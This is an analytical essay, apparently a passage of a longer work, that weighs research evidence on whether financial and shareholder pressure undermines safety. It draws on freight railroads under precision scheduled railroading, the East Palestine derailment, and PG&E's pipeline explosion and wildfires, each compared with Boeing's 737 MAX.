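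The estimated effect is about 2.4% of the average injury rate. Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate an effect of 8.7% for a larger rise in cash flow, but that figure depends on their guess at how much cash the tax holiday provided. When they matched workplaces only within the same industry, the estimate was statistically significant in just one of their two models.

The study included two similar tests, one on companies whose debts fell due during the 2008 financial crisis and one on workplaces outside the oil business that belonged to oil companies. Both results agreed with the first, although the oil test involved only 19 companies and the groups compared in the crisis test were already following different trends. Each of the three tests has weaknesses, but it is hard to think of one hidden factor that would explain all three results.

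Other studies link debt to worse safety. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to bankruptcy, had more frequent and more serious product recalls. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after companies broke the conditions of their loans, which gives lenders more say in how a company is run. In that case, the pressure to cut costs came from banks rather than shareholders.

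These findings give little support to the financialization explanation. Boeing's operating cash flow nearly doubled from 2013 to 2018, so on this evidence it should have become safer. Cohn and Wardlaw found fewer injuries at companies that paid higher dividends, presumably because companies pay more when they have cash to spare. They didn't test buybacks, but a large payout is not in itself a sign of danger. The research on cash shortages fits Boeing much better in the period after regulators grounded the MAX.

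### Too many orders

A company with plenty of cash can still face pressure to keep producing. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines US metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When prices rose, so did injuries and breaches of safety rules. Stopping work to fix a hazard costs more when each extra ton is worth more. But extra cash reduced injuries when it came without an increase in the value of extra output.

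Boeing was in much the same position as a mine during a price boom. It had thousands of orders for the MAX and kept raising output in 2018 even though the Renton factory had fallen behind. A family firm or a state-owned aircraft maker with the same orders would also have been tempted to keep production going.

### Earnings forecasts

A company's share price often falls if its earnings per share miss stock-market analysts' forecasts. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) tested whether managers neglect safety to avoid missing these forecasts. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, they had injury records for workplaces belonging to 868 companies. They focused on companies that met the forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents a share, since these were the most likely to have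 made a special effort to meet it.

Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat earnings forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, describes this as one worker in 24 injured each year instead of one in 27. Employees at the companies with higher injury rates also had heavier workloads, and those companies had made unusual cuts in discretionary spending, such as training and maintenance.

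A general shortage of money can't easily explain this, because companies that missed their forecasts were presumably worse off than those that just met them, yet had fewer injuries. The companies that just met forecasts might still differ in some other way, perhaps in having more controlling managers. In their 2017 summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers and workers may not realise that rushing to raise output causes injuries.

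Airlines show a similar pattern. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that for every 10% that profit was above or below the target, the chance of an accident was 7% lower. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that accidents become less common as profits rise. Madsen's result makes sense if managers cut corners mainly when a small saving will get them to the target.

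The saving needed can be tiny compared with a business as large as Boeing's. Boeing had an average of 636 million shares in 2016, so two cents a share came to about $13 million. A company with billions of dollars in cash could still be tempted to put off some testing to save that much. It is unknown if Boeing did so, and the injury studies can't show whether it did.

Attention from analysts may also improve safety. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries and were more likely to tie their chief executive's pay to safety. Analysts could both help and harm safety if they discourage neglect they can see but encourage neglect that is hidden from them. For example, an analyst can ask about injury figures but would probably not have known to ask how many sensors MCAS used.

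### Executives' pay

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, often the price on the day of the grant. If the fixed price is $100 and the shares rise to $150, the option is worth $50. If the shares fall to $60, the option is worth nothing, but the executive hasn't lost $40, as a shareholder who bought at $100 has. Options can therefore encourage executives to take risks.

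Wowak, Mannor and Wowak tested whether paying chief executives in stock options is linked to product recalls, using a sample of 386 chief executives of food, consumer-goods and health-care companies from 2004 to 2011. Gilroy (2015) reports in *Throwing caution to the wind* that companies had more recalls when options had made up a larger share of the chief executive's pay over the previous two years. The link was weaker for longer-serving executives, and there was little or no link for founders. Morgenson (2015) suggests in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* that founders are more cautious because they usually own many shares and care about their reputations.

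The study's main weakness is that boards choose how to pay their executives. A board that wants a bold strategy may grant more options, and the strategy, rather than the options, may lead to recalls. The study is also only a rough guide to Boeing, whose executives had incentives besides options. The researchers did not study share grants, which lose value when the price falls and so may encourage more caution.

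Recalls are a questionable measure of safety, too. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) point out that when managers recall a product voluntarily, they choose to disclose bad news. A company that hides its defects will look safer than one that admits them. For example, a study that counted notices to airlines would have missed the MAX's faulty sensor alert, because Boeing never sent a notice about it.

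### Leaving the stock market

If stock-market pressure makes companies less safe, they should become safer after leaving the market. A company leaves the market in a private-equity buyout, when an investment firm buys all of its shares, usually with a lot of borrowed money. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied buyouts of listed US companies from 1997 to 2007. It compared injuries in the four years before and after each buyout with injuries at workplaces of similar size in the same industry.

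After the buyouts, injury rates fell by 11% to 15% relative to the comparison group, mostly from the second year onwards. Government inspectors also found fewer violations, so the companies probably weren't just leaving more injuries unreported. Injury rates fell even though buyouts add debt, which Cohn and Wardlaw had linked to more injuries.

Some of the details suggest that injuries fell because the companies were freed from stock-market pressure. Injuries fell most at companies that had been followed by many analysts, had shareholders who traded often, or showed signs of having inflated their earnings. A former private-equity executive told the researchers that owners sometimes planned for profits to fall for two years while they invested, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment."

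But the new owners also collected more data, supervised managers more closely and sold businesses that were a distraction. Any of these changes could have reduced injuries even if the company had stayed listed. In the summary of an early draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) linked the fall in injuries to relief from short-term market pressure, but in the final version they called any such conclusion speculative. That caution seems right, although the study is still some of the best evidence that listing matters.

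Private-equity owners also want high returns, and they have a worse record in health care. Atul Gupta and co-authors found that patients on short stays in US nursing homes were about 10% more likely to die within 90 days if private equity owned the home. Song and colleagues compared hospitals before and after private-equity takeovers and, according to HealthExec's *When private equity moves in, safety performance falls off*, found more harm to patients from hospital care after the takeovers, probably because of staff shortages. Deaths in these hospitals were slightly lower, possibly because the hospitals treated younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere.

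The results may differ depending on who gets hurt. When workers are injured, their employer loses working time and may have to pay higher wages and insurance premiums. A frail patient is less able to judge the quality of care or to leave. Airline passengers are in a similar position, because they can't inspect an aircraft's software.

Profit and safety can also go together. In 2014 the economist Catherine Hausman studied US nuclear reactors that regulated utilities had sold to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Safety did not get worse, and on some measures it improved. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner has an immediate reason to prevent faults. Boeing had no such immediate reason to look for a hidden flaw in MCAS, because finding one before certification would have delayed sales and a missed flaw would cost the company money only after an aircraft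 crashed.

### Why injuries are a poor guide to disasters

Most of these studies count injuries because disasters are too rare. Suppose researchers followed 100 planemakers for ten years, and each normally had a 0.1% chance of a major accident in any year. They would expect one accident. If careless management tripled the risk at every company, they would expect three, but there would still be a 20% chance of seeing one or none. If each company had 1,000 employees, there would be about 40,000 injuries over the same ten years at the average rate in Cohn and Wardlaw's data.

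Injuries and disasters often have different causes. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the most common causes of injuries at work are contact with objects, falls and overexertion. A company can prevent many of these injuries with clear floors and speed limits for forklifts, but those measures don't address design flaws such as MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers. Investigators found that managers had removed a replacement valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years, as Cohn and colleagues note. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker later concluded that BP had relied on injury rates to judge refinery safety, which gave it false confidence. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this problem.

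Coal mining is one of the few industries in which researchers can study both kinds of risk. Government inspectors visit US mines several times a year and record how likely each violation is to cause an accident. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) covers 4,257 mines and compares the same mine before and after its owner's listing status changed, usually because a listed company bought the mine or its owner went public.

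In coal mines under listed owners, violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%. Neither more dangerous violations nor injuries increased significantly, but deaths rose by 0.097 per mine per year, an increase more than four times the average of 0.022. Miners also produced 13% more coal per hour, so an investor who looked only at injuries and output would have missed the rise in deaths.

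The estimate for deaths is too large to take literally. Listed companies made up 22% of the yearly observations, so 0.097 extra deaths a year at each of their mines would account for almost every death in the study, but unlisted mines had fatal accidents too. Only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed, and a mine that gets a new owner may change for reasons unrelated to the stock market. The rise in unlikely hazards is more believable than the estimate for deaths, because inspectors recorded far more violations than deaths.

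The increase in violations came entirely in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry think this is because shareholders can't tell whether poor results are due to low prices or bad managers, so managers try harder to keep profits up. Boeing's profits were mostly growing from 2013 to 2018, which weakens the comparison.

Another of their results fits Boeing better. When the government closed or moved an inspection office, leaving mines much farther from their inspectors, violations rose at listed mines but not at unlisted ones. If planemakers behave similarly, the FAA took a greater risk by delegating so much of the MAX's certification to a listed company than it would have with a privately owned one.

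## Freight railroads under precision scheduled railroading

Shareholders' role is much clearer at North America's large freight railroads than at Boeing, where it is hard to tell whether managers were responding to shareholders or to Airbus. Activist investors, who buy a stake in a company to press its managers for changes, campaigned for a cheaper way of running trains and twice installed the same man as chief executive to introduce it.

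### How the method works

Railroads traditionally held a freight train in the yard until enough loaded cars had arrived. Under precision scheduled railroading, or PSR, trains leave on a fixed timetable and take cars to their destination as directly as possible. The cars spend less time idle, so a railroad can close yards and carry the same freight with fewer cars and locomotives. Most railroads that adopted PSR also began to run fewer, longer trains. A US freight train generally has a crew of two, so combining two trains into one halves the crew needed.

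Railroad executive Hunter Harrison developed precision scheduled railroading (PSR), and Canadian National began using it in 1998. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Freight Rail* (2022) that six of the seven largest railroads had adopted some version of it. One railroad's annual report described the method as "relentlessly identifying and eliminating every unnecessary step, every unproductive asset".

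Investors judge the results by the operating ratio, which is operating costs divided by revenue. According to GAO, the average for the largest railroads fell from 73% in 2011 to 62% in 2021, so they kept $38 of every $100 in revenue, up from $27. But the ratio had already fallen from 85% to 73% between 2000 and 2010, when only Canadian National was using PSR.

Like return on net assets at Boeing, the operating ratio can reward managers for shrinking the business. Suppose the railroad that spends $62 to earn $100 in revenue turns away freight that brings in $20 and costs $18 to carry. Its profit falls from $38 to $36, but its operating ratio improves from 62% to 55%. As in Stein's model, the ratio also rewards savings that may cost more later, such as employing fewer mechanics.

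### The investors' campaigns

Pershing Square, a hedge fund run by Bill Ackman, brought PSR to Canadian Pacific. In 2011 it bought a stake of about 12% and proposed Harrison as chief executive, but the board refused. The existing chief executive resigned in May 2012, just before a shareholder vote, and all seven of the fund's candidates joined the board. Harrison took over that summer. The railroad's operating ratio fell from 81% in 2011 to 59% by 2016.

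Paul Hilal, a former partner at Pershing Square, then started his own fund, Mantle Ridge, and chose to invest in CSX, a railroad in the eastern United States. In January 2017, CSX's share price rose by more than a fifth in a day on the news that Hilal and Harrison were working together, before Harrison had changed anything. CSX made Harrison chief executive in March. He died that December, but CSX kept the method, and its operating ratio fell from 69% in 2016 to 60% in 2018. Union Pacific adopted PSR in 2018, and Kansas City Southern and Norfolk Southern followed in 2019. Their managers had presumably noticed that CSX's share price had risen and that its previous chief executive had been replaced.

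In February 2024 Ancora, an investment firm in Ohio, began a campaign at Norfolk Southern. The railroad's chief executive, Alan Shaw, wanted to keep spare crews and locomotives during slowdowns so that service wouldn't collapse when business recovered. Ancora thought this wasteful and wanted an operating ratio below 60% within three years. It also attacked Shaw's handling of a derailment the year before in East Palestine, Ohio. Most rail unions backed Shaw, but those representing locomotive engineers and track workers supported Ancora. In May shareholders elected three of Ancora's seven candidates, too few to remove Shaw. The board dismissed Shaw that September over a relationship with a colleague.

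### What the accident figures show

According to GAO, employment at the seven largest railroads fell 28%, from nearly 159,000 people in 2011 to just under 115,000 in 2021. The railroads also carried 11% less freight, adjusted for distance, so the number of staff per unit of freight fell by about a fifth. The deepest cuts, almost 40%, were among workers who maintain locomotives and cars.

Accidents and derailments per million train-miles fluctuated at every railroad over the decade. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad safety, told GAO that it had found no statistically significant link between the timing of PSR and the number of accidents. It called the data inconclusive because it couldn't separate the effects of PSR from those of other changes, such as the pandemic. Its officials also pointed out that neglected equipment can take time to deteriorate enough to cause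 an accident. One railroad said its derailments increased when it introduced PSR, then decreased once employees got used to it.

Derailment rates per train-mile are hard to interpret when trains are getting longer. Suppose a railroad carries the same freight with half as many trains and its derailments fall from ten a year to eight. Derailments per train-mile rise by 60%, but derailments per ton of freight fall by 20%.

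The industry prefers to compare safety over longer periods. *Freight Train Length* (2024), from the Minnesota railroad association MRRA, uses federal data to show that the derailment rate had fallen by 30% since 2000 and the rate of accidents involving hazardous materials by 75%. These are large improvements, but most of the big railroads adopted PSR only in 2017 or later. The figures can't show whether safety would have improved faster without it.

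### Longer trains

*Long Freight Trains* (2024), a National Academies report requested by Congress, mainly concerns manifest trains, which mix many kinds of loaded and empty cars. If the front of such a train brakes before the rear, the cars behind push forward and can force a light car off the rails. If the locomotives pull hard on a curve, the train tends to straighten and can drag cars off the inside of the bend. Placing heavy cars and extra locomotives carefully reduces these forces, but this gets more complicated as the train gets longer.

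The Academies' committee therefore counted only derailments that investigators had attributed to how the crew handled the train or how the railroad had assembled it. The four largest US railroads had about 4 of these derailments per trillion ton-miles in 2016, 18 in 2020 and 14 in 2021. Across 18 years of data, each of the four had higher rates when its trains were longer. Norfolk Southern accounted for 11 of the 16 highest yearly rates, which suggests that some railroads manage long trains better than others.

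The timing fits less well, because the average long-distance train grew most in 2021, from about 72 cars to 89, and the derailment rate fell that year. The committee was also unsure whether PSR was the main reason for longer manifest trains. Transport Topics' *Long Trains Pose Derailment Danger, Report Says* notes that average train length had already grown by about 25% from 2008 to 2017.

The committee could have tested the connection properly if it had known the length and type of each train, including those that didn't derail. It asked the railroads for this information through their trade body, the Association of American Railroads (AAR). According to the National Academies, the railroads offered only heavily aggregated data and wanted to approve the methods of analysis in advance, so the committee had to work without the detailed data. The AAR's *Freight Trains Are Safe at Any Length*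 defends the industry by saying that railroads supplied "substantial amounts of data".

Madsen, Dillon and colleagues, in *The Relationship between Freight Train Length and the Risk of Derailment* (2024), worked around the missing data by using collisions at level crossings in which a driver had tried to beat the train. Drivers can rarely see how long an approaching train is, so the trains in these collisions should be a fairly random sample of the trains passing through. If long trains are more common among derailments than among these collisions in the same county and year, they are probably more likely to derail.

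By this method, a 100-car train's odds of derailing are about 2.2 times those of a 50-car train. Even though a railroad needs only half as many 100-car trains to haul the same number of cars, its overall odds of a derailment are 11% higher than with 50-car trains. With 200-car trains, they are 24% higher.

The overall increase in derailments from longer trains is much less certain than Madsen and colleagues suggest. They give a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 12% for switching from 50-car to 100-car trains, but their regression implies a much wider range. In it, a train's odds of derailing grow with its length raised to the power 1.15, with a standard error of 0.10. If the power were exactly 1, doubling the length would double each train's risk and halve the number of trains, leaving the total unchanged. The estimate is only one and a half standard errors above 1, so the switch could change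 derailments by anywhere from a 3% decrease to a 27% increase.

Other critics objected to the study's data. In *Rail safety experts question conclusions of long-train derailment study* (Stephens, 2024), Christopher Barkan, a railroad engineering professor at the University of Illinois, pointed out that the study measured train length by the number of cars, although 50 of the long, jointed cars that carry containers can stretch five times as far as 50 hopper cars. Gary Wolf, a derailment investigator, complained that the study included derailments that had nothing to do with train length. The National Academies avoided Wolf's problem by selecting derailments by cause, but didn't estimate whether longer trains raise the total number of derailments.

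Derailments could do more damage even if there are fewer of them. When a long train derails, more cars tend to leave the track, which makes a release of hazardous material more likely.

### East Palestine

On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern train about 9,300 feet long derailed in East Palestine, some of them carrying hazardous chemicals. Nobody died, but more than 2,000 residents had to leave their homes. The NTSB, which investigates railroad accidents as well as air crashes, concluded that a wheel bearing had overheated and failed, causing an axle to separate (Trains' *NTSB releases final East Palestine report*). Video showed the bearing on fire for more than 20 miles beforehand.

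Railroads put heat detectors beside the track to catch failing bearings, and this train passed three. The first measured the bearing at 38°F above the air temperature. The second, about 11 miles farther at Salem, measured 103°F above. Norfolk Southern's rules required crews to stop only at 170°F or more, so the Salem reading produced only a low-priority alert at a remote monitoring desk. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators found the Salem detector hadn't measured the temperature accurately. The third detector, another 19 miles away in East Palestine, measured 253°F and gave the crew their first warning, too late to prevent the derailment.

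Three days later, Norfolk Southern and its contractors blew open five tank cars of vinyl chloride and burned the contents because they feared an explosion. The NTSB found that this was unnecessary. The chemical's manufacturer had told the contractors that it didn't believe a dangerous reaction was under way, but the contractors didn't tell the fire chief in charge.

The NTSB found that the distance between detectors and the railroad's rules for responding to them had left the crew without enough warning, but it did not name PSR, staff cuts or the train's length as the probable cause. The spacing and the rules are obviously connected to cost, since detectors are expensive and a lower threshold would stop more trains. But a railroad that ignored its operating ratio might have made the same choices, particularly since, according to Roll Call (2024), the federal government neither required nor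 regulated the detectors.

In both the East Palestine derailment and the 737 MAX crashes, a company relied on a safeguard that depended heavily on one sensor reading, and regulators allowed it. The evidence that financial pressure led to this choice is weaker for East Palestine, because investigators have published nothing comparable to the MAX engineers' emails about training costs.

### The railroads and the unions

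Railroads argue that fewer trains mean fewer chances for something to go wrong, and that new technology lets them work safely with fewer people. The Association of American Railroads has said that main-line accident rates fell over a decade in which trains got longer. The railroad magazine *Trains* noted that those overall rates don't show whether trains longer than 7,500 feet derail more often than shorter ones.

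Union representatives and safety inspectors told GAO about problems that accident rates might not yet reflect. Conductors now do some of the pre-departure checks that trained mechanics used to do, often with less time. Inspectors had seen more broken wheels and other defects in some places. One union representative said that a railroad had cut classroom training for new engineers and conductors from 18 weeks to 6.

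Unions have an interest in protecting jobs and railroads have an interest in cutting them, but some of these claims would be easy to check. For example, a regulator could compare how many defects conductors and mechanics find on similar trains. Federal rules require the large railroads to have a risk-reduction programme. But the National Academies found that the rules don't require them to assess every major change in operations, such as running longer trains, and that the regulator doesn't verify the quality of the assessments they do make.

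### The proposed merger

Union Pacific wants to buy Norfolk Southern for $85 billion, which would create the first railroad to span the United States, with 50,000 miles of track (Trimble, 2026, *Union Pacific CEO makes case for $85B Norfolk Southern merger amid pushback*). In August 2026 the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroad mergers, set a schedule for reviewing the application. The board then unanimously refused requests to dismiss the application, according to Union Pacific (2026), and has since begun an environmental review. Workers, shippers and rival railroads have opposed the deal, although one union has signed an agreement that protects its members' jobs for life.

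Union Pacific had a series of fatal collisions in 1997, the year after it bought another large railroad, Southern Pacific. Regulators later began requiring merging large railroads to submit a plan for combining their operations safely. In the new merger with Norfolk Southern, regulators will have to judge how well Union Pacific can run a network on which Norfolk Southern had the worst record for handling long trains.

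### Investor pressure without an Airbus

At Canadian Pacific and CSX, activist investors chose the chief executive, knew his method in advance and got the cost cuts they wanted. These cases make it more believable that shareholders can change how a safety-critical company works, but they aren't evidence that shareholders did so at Boeing, where no activist investor ever imposed a chief executive.

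The railroads also faced no competing product like the A320neo. They compete with trucks and barges, but GAO notes that some customers are served by only one railroad and have no affordable alternative. Competition therefore explains less of the railroads' cost cutting than of Boeing's.

BNSF offers a rough comparison. It belongs to the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway, so activists can't buy its shares directly, and it is the only one of the seven that doesn't report using PSR. It cut its workforce by 9% from 2011 to 2021, while CSX and Norfolk Southern each cut theirs by 39%. Yet BNSF also had more derailments caused by train handling and makeup in years when its trains were longer. Investor pressure seems to have greatly reduced railroad employment, but nobody has shown that it made a serious accident more likely.

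## Pacific Gas and Electric: dividends, deferred maintenance and wildfires

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California, and its parent company is publicly traded. Most of its customers can't switch to another company's pipes or wires, so it has no rival comparable to Airbus. Its equipment has caused several disasters since 2010, and regulators, prosecutors and a federal judge have linked some of them to money it didn't spend on maintenance.

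### How a regulated utility makes money

The California Public Utilities Commission sets PG&E's prices in a proceeding called a rate case, which took place every three years, according to the commission's *PG&E Spending Accountability Report*. The commission estimates the utility's costs and adds a profit equal to a percentage of the money shareholders have invested in pipes, wires and other lasting equipment. Maintenance counts as an expense, so customers pay for it but the utility earns no profit on it.

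Once the commission has set prices, customers pay them whether or not the utility does the work it forecast. This invented example, which leaves out tax and other costs, assumes that shareholders have invested $1 billion, the allowed return is 11%, and the utility puts off a fifth of its maintenance.

| Each year | Work done as forecast | Some work put off |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by customers | $210 million | $210 million |
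| Spent on maintenance | $100 million | $80 million |
| Left for shareholders | $110 million | $130 million |
| Return | 11% | 13% |

By the next rate case, shareholders have gained an extra $60 million. The rule is sensible, because a company that had to hand back every saving would have little reason to look for any. But the commission can't easily tell a real saving from postponed work, much as investors can't in Stein's model. Customers may pay twice if the utility later asks again for money to do the postponed work. Under the settlement of its 2017 rate case, PG&E has to justify such requests.

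### The San Bruno explosion

On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. PG&E had installed the pipe in 1956 with an incomplete weld that anyone inspecting it could have seen. Budget cuts in the years before the explosion may have kept PG&E from finding the defect.

The commission's staff hired Overland Consulting to audit the gas transmission business. The audit found that from 1999 to 2010 the business took in $430 million more than it needed to earn its authorized profit, according to a legal brief by the Division of Ratepayer Advocates (2013), which represented customers in the case against PG&E. PG&E's own expert estimated a larger surplus, and calculated that shareholders had earned about 14.6% a year when the commission had authorized 11.2%.

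PG&E was also replacing far less pipe. In 2000 it dropped a programme that committed it to replacing 15 miles a year, and Overland found that it replaced only about 25 miles over the next 11 years. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, gave the California Public Utilities Commission different figures that also showed a fall, from 24.1 miles a year to 4.4. An internal PG&E budget document listed the change as a saving of $60 million over the life of the programme.

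From 2008 managers cut the budget of the group that checked the condition of the pipes.

| Year | Requested ($ million) | Approved ($ million) | Spent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 23.4 | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| 2009 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 15.5 |
| 2010 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 16.9 |

Over three years the group spent $21 million less than it had first requested, an amount smaller than the average annual surplus. It saved money partly by replacing in-line inspection, in which a device travels through the pipe, with a cheaper method of checking for corrosion on the outside. According to the Division of Ratepayer Advocates, PG&E later admitted that an in-line inspection would have revealed the defects in the San Bruno pipeline.

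PG&E replied that no operator could reasonably have prevented the explosion once the pipe was in the ground, and that its practices were normal for the industry. *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, by PG&E's consultants at Brattle, calculated that the company had spent at least as much on gas transmission as the commission had authorized. Both calculations could be right if revenue was higher than expected. In that case PG&E didn't divert money meant for gas transmission, but it still cut inspections while earning more than its authorized profit.

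A second Overland audit, of the smaller pipes that serve homes and businesses, comes closer to showing that PG&E diverted money. Associated Press' *Audit* (2013) reported that the company had collected more than $50 million for this network and not spent it there, though Overland couldn't say exactly where the money went.

The California Public Utilities Commission (2015) treated the budget cuts as a separate violation. It found that PG&E had made its system unsafe by "continuously cutting its safety-related budgets" from January 2008 until the explosion. It also found that PG&E had raised the pressure in the San Bruno line every five years to avoid tests that might have exposed a bad weld.

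The commission imposed a penalty of $1.6 billion, its largest ever, as Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations* reported. Shareholders had to pay for $850 million of safety improvements, and PG&E could not earn a profit on most of that investment. Otherwise, PG&E could have profited from replacing pipes it had neglected. In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of five counts of knowingly violating pipeline safety standards and one of obstructing the investigation. The court put the company on probation for five years.

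### The Camp Fire

PG&E was still on probation when its power lines started a series of wildfires. The state fire agency, Cal Fire, blamed PG&E's equipment for 17 of the 21 major fires in northern California's wine country in October 2017. Those 17 fires killed 22 people.

On 8 November 2018 a worn metal hook broke on a tower on PG&E's Caribou-Palermo transmission line, in the hills of Butte County. The live wire it held hit the tower, and sparks fell onto dry grass. The resulting Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise. It killed 85 people and burned 18,804 buildings, according to UPI (2019). Cal Fire found that a second fire started nearby when vegetation touched another PG&E line, but the first fire soon overtook it.

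The hook was nearly a century old. The county's prosecutor concluded in 2020 that PG&E had made inspections of its old transmission lines less frequent and less thorough over the years. A summary of the investigation, quoted by KPBS, blamed a "corporate culture of elevating profits over safety". PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter but maintained that it valued public safety above all else. It was fined $3.5 million, about $42,000 per count, and also agreed to pay billions in compensation.

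More frequent inspections might not have been enough. William Alsup, the judge supervising PG&E's probation, wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (2020) that contractors had climbed towers on the line only days before the fire and reported no worn hooks. After the fire, inspectors found 32 hooks on the same line that needed replacing immediately. PG&E's form recorded only whether such parts were in poor condition, so the company had no record of how fast they were wearing out.

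### Dividends and trees

Alsup made the most direct accusation about shareholders, writing that for years PG&E had "cheated on maintenance of its grid" to enlarge dividends, bonuses and political contributions. In an earlier order, quoted in ABC7 News' *Federal judge criticizes PG&E's wildfire record, demands action*, he noted that PG&E had paid dividends of $1 billion in 2016 and $921 million in 2017 while leaving thousands of trees standing that it knew to be hazards. He put the dividends at $4.5 billion at a hearing in April 2019 (WFSU, 2019) and at nearly $5 billion that July (KQED, *Judge Orders PG&E to Answer Newspaper Report*). The larger sums presumably cover more years.

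Alsup barred PG&E from paying dividends until it complied with tree-clearing rules. The ban made little difference at first, because PG&E had suspended its dividend in December 2017, almost a year before the Camp Fire.

PG&E argued in its *Response to Second Order to Show Cause* (2019) that a ban on dividends would make the system less safe. The company regularly spends more cash than it brings in, so it has to sell new shares to pay for improvements, and investors buy utility shares largely for the dividends. This argument is good for new towers and pipes but much weaker for tree trimming, which customers pay for through their rates as an operating expense.

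But Alsup's account also omits a restriction on PG&E's tree-trimming money. California put that money in a balancing account, which returned anything unspent to customers, so the company couldn't simply turn it into dividends. PG&E could have used profits to clear more trees than the commission had budgeted for, but it paid dividends to shareholders instead. Because Alsup was supervising PG&E's probation rather than holding a trial on this question, nobody had to prove that the dividends had caused the backlog.

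By 2020 money alone couldn't quickly clear the backlog of tree work. PG&E had more than 1,000 contractors looking for dangerous trees and about 5,000 cutting them, yet Alsup expected the work to take close to a decade. A court-appointed monitor checked more than 550 miles of line and found 3,280 risky trees that contractors had missed. In ten cases PG&E's records showed tree work that nobody had done. This is close to the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because it is easier to count the miles inspected than to measure how carefully they were inspected. Alsup ordered PG&E to hire its own inspectors to check the contractors, which partly reversed its outsourcing, as Boeing did after the 787.

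Meanwhile, PG&E began switching off lines before windstorms. It did so eight times in 2019, leaving as many as two million people without power, according to KQED's *Judge Rips PG&E for Poor Safety Record Leading to Wildfires*. Crews then found 365 trees and limbs on the switched-off lines, and PG&E thought 291 of them would probably have caused sparks. Alsup credited the company with saving lives but saw the fallen trees as proof of how much maintenance it had neglected.

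### Drought, housing and the law

PG&E's defenders can point out that the state approved its prices and authorized its profits. PG&E also complained that the commission and customers' advocates had challenged or refused some of its requests for safety funding. But one of its executives acknowledged that over 30 years the commission had generally let the company recover its costs.

Drought and bark beetles had killed many trees, and PG&E started a special programme to deal with them in 2014. More people had also moved into wooded hills, where a spark can destroy a town. Tens of millions of trees could touch PG&E's overhead lines, which run for about 100,000 miles, and a tree that passes inspection one day can become a hazard the next. PG&E estimated that Alsup's first, more sweeping plan would cost $150 billion in a single year (Insurance Journal, *Judge Orders PG&E Compliance With Fire-Safety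 Laws*, 2019). That is almost 80 times the dividends for 2016 and 2017 together.

Alsup rejected the drought explanation in a final report quoted by Courthouse News, because state law had required PG&E to clear dangerous trees all along. Drought helps explain why the fires spread so far, but not why the hook failed.

California's courts can make a utility pay for property its equipment burns even if the utility wasn't negligent. PG&E's huge settlements are therefore weak evidence of neglect, and its guilty plea is much stronger. The rule should also have made PG&E unusually careful, though less so once the possible damage exceeded what the company could pay.

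### Fires at other utilities

Other utilities' equipment has also started deadly fires. In January 2025 the Eaton Fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings in and around Altadena, near Los Angeles. The US government has sued Southern California Edison, another utility with public shareholders, alleging that its equipment started the fire, and Edison has acknowledged that this is possible.

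A utility with no shareholders can also start wildfires. In October 2019 wind blew a branch onto a power line owned by the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, a city utility, and the resulting Getty Fire destroyed ten homes. PG&E's fires did far more damage, but PG&E also has far more line in remote forests. A fair comparison of public and private utilities would measure fires per mile of line in similar terrain and separate the fires caused by neglect.

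### Since the bankruptcy

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and emerged on 1 July 2020, after agreeing to pay $25.5 billion for fire damage, according to Claims Journal (2020). It had a new chief executive and a new board, but the fires continued. In 2021 a tree touching a PG&E line started the Dixie Fire, the second-largest in California's history. When the probation ended in January 2022, Alsup wrote that PG&E had "gone on a crime spree" and remained a menace to the state.

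PG&E has since adjusted many lines to shut off within a fraction of a second when something touches them. It reported that this reduced fires on those lines in 2022 by about two thirds compared with the 2018 to 2020 average. The settings also cause more power cuts for customers.

PG&E's customers also pay through their bills. Residential electricity rates roughly doubled in the ten years to 2024, partly because of wildfire work. In 2021 the company announced plans to bury 10,000 miles of line. Burying a line removes most of its fire risk, but it also adds to the investment on which shareholders earn a profit, which trimming trees does not. Critics want PG&E to use more insulated overhead wire, which is cheaper. PG&E resumed dividends in early 2024 at one cent a share each quarter, down from 53 cents in 2017.

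### PG&E and Boeing

Investigators linked financial motives to unsafe equipment more directly at PG&E than anyone has at Boeing. PG&E's own documents show that managers cut pipeline replacement and inspection to save money, and the regulator ruled that these cuts made the system unsafe. No comparable Boeing document connects the design of MCAS with shareholder payouts or the share price. PG&E's managers also weren't under deadline pressure from a competitor.

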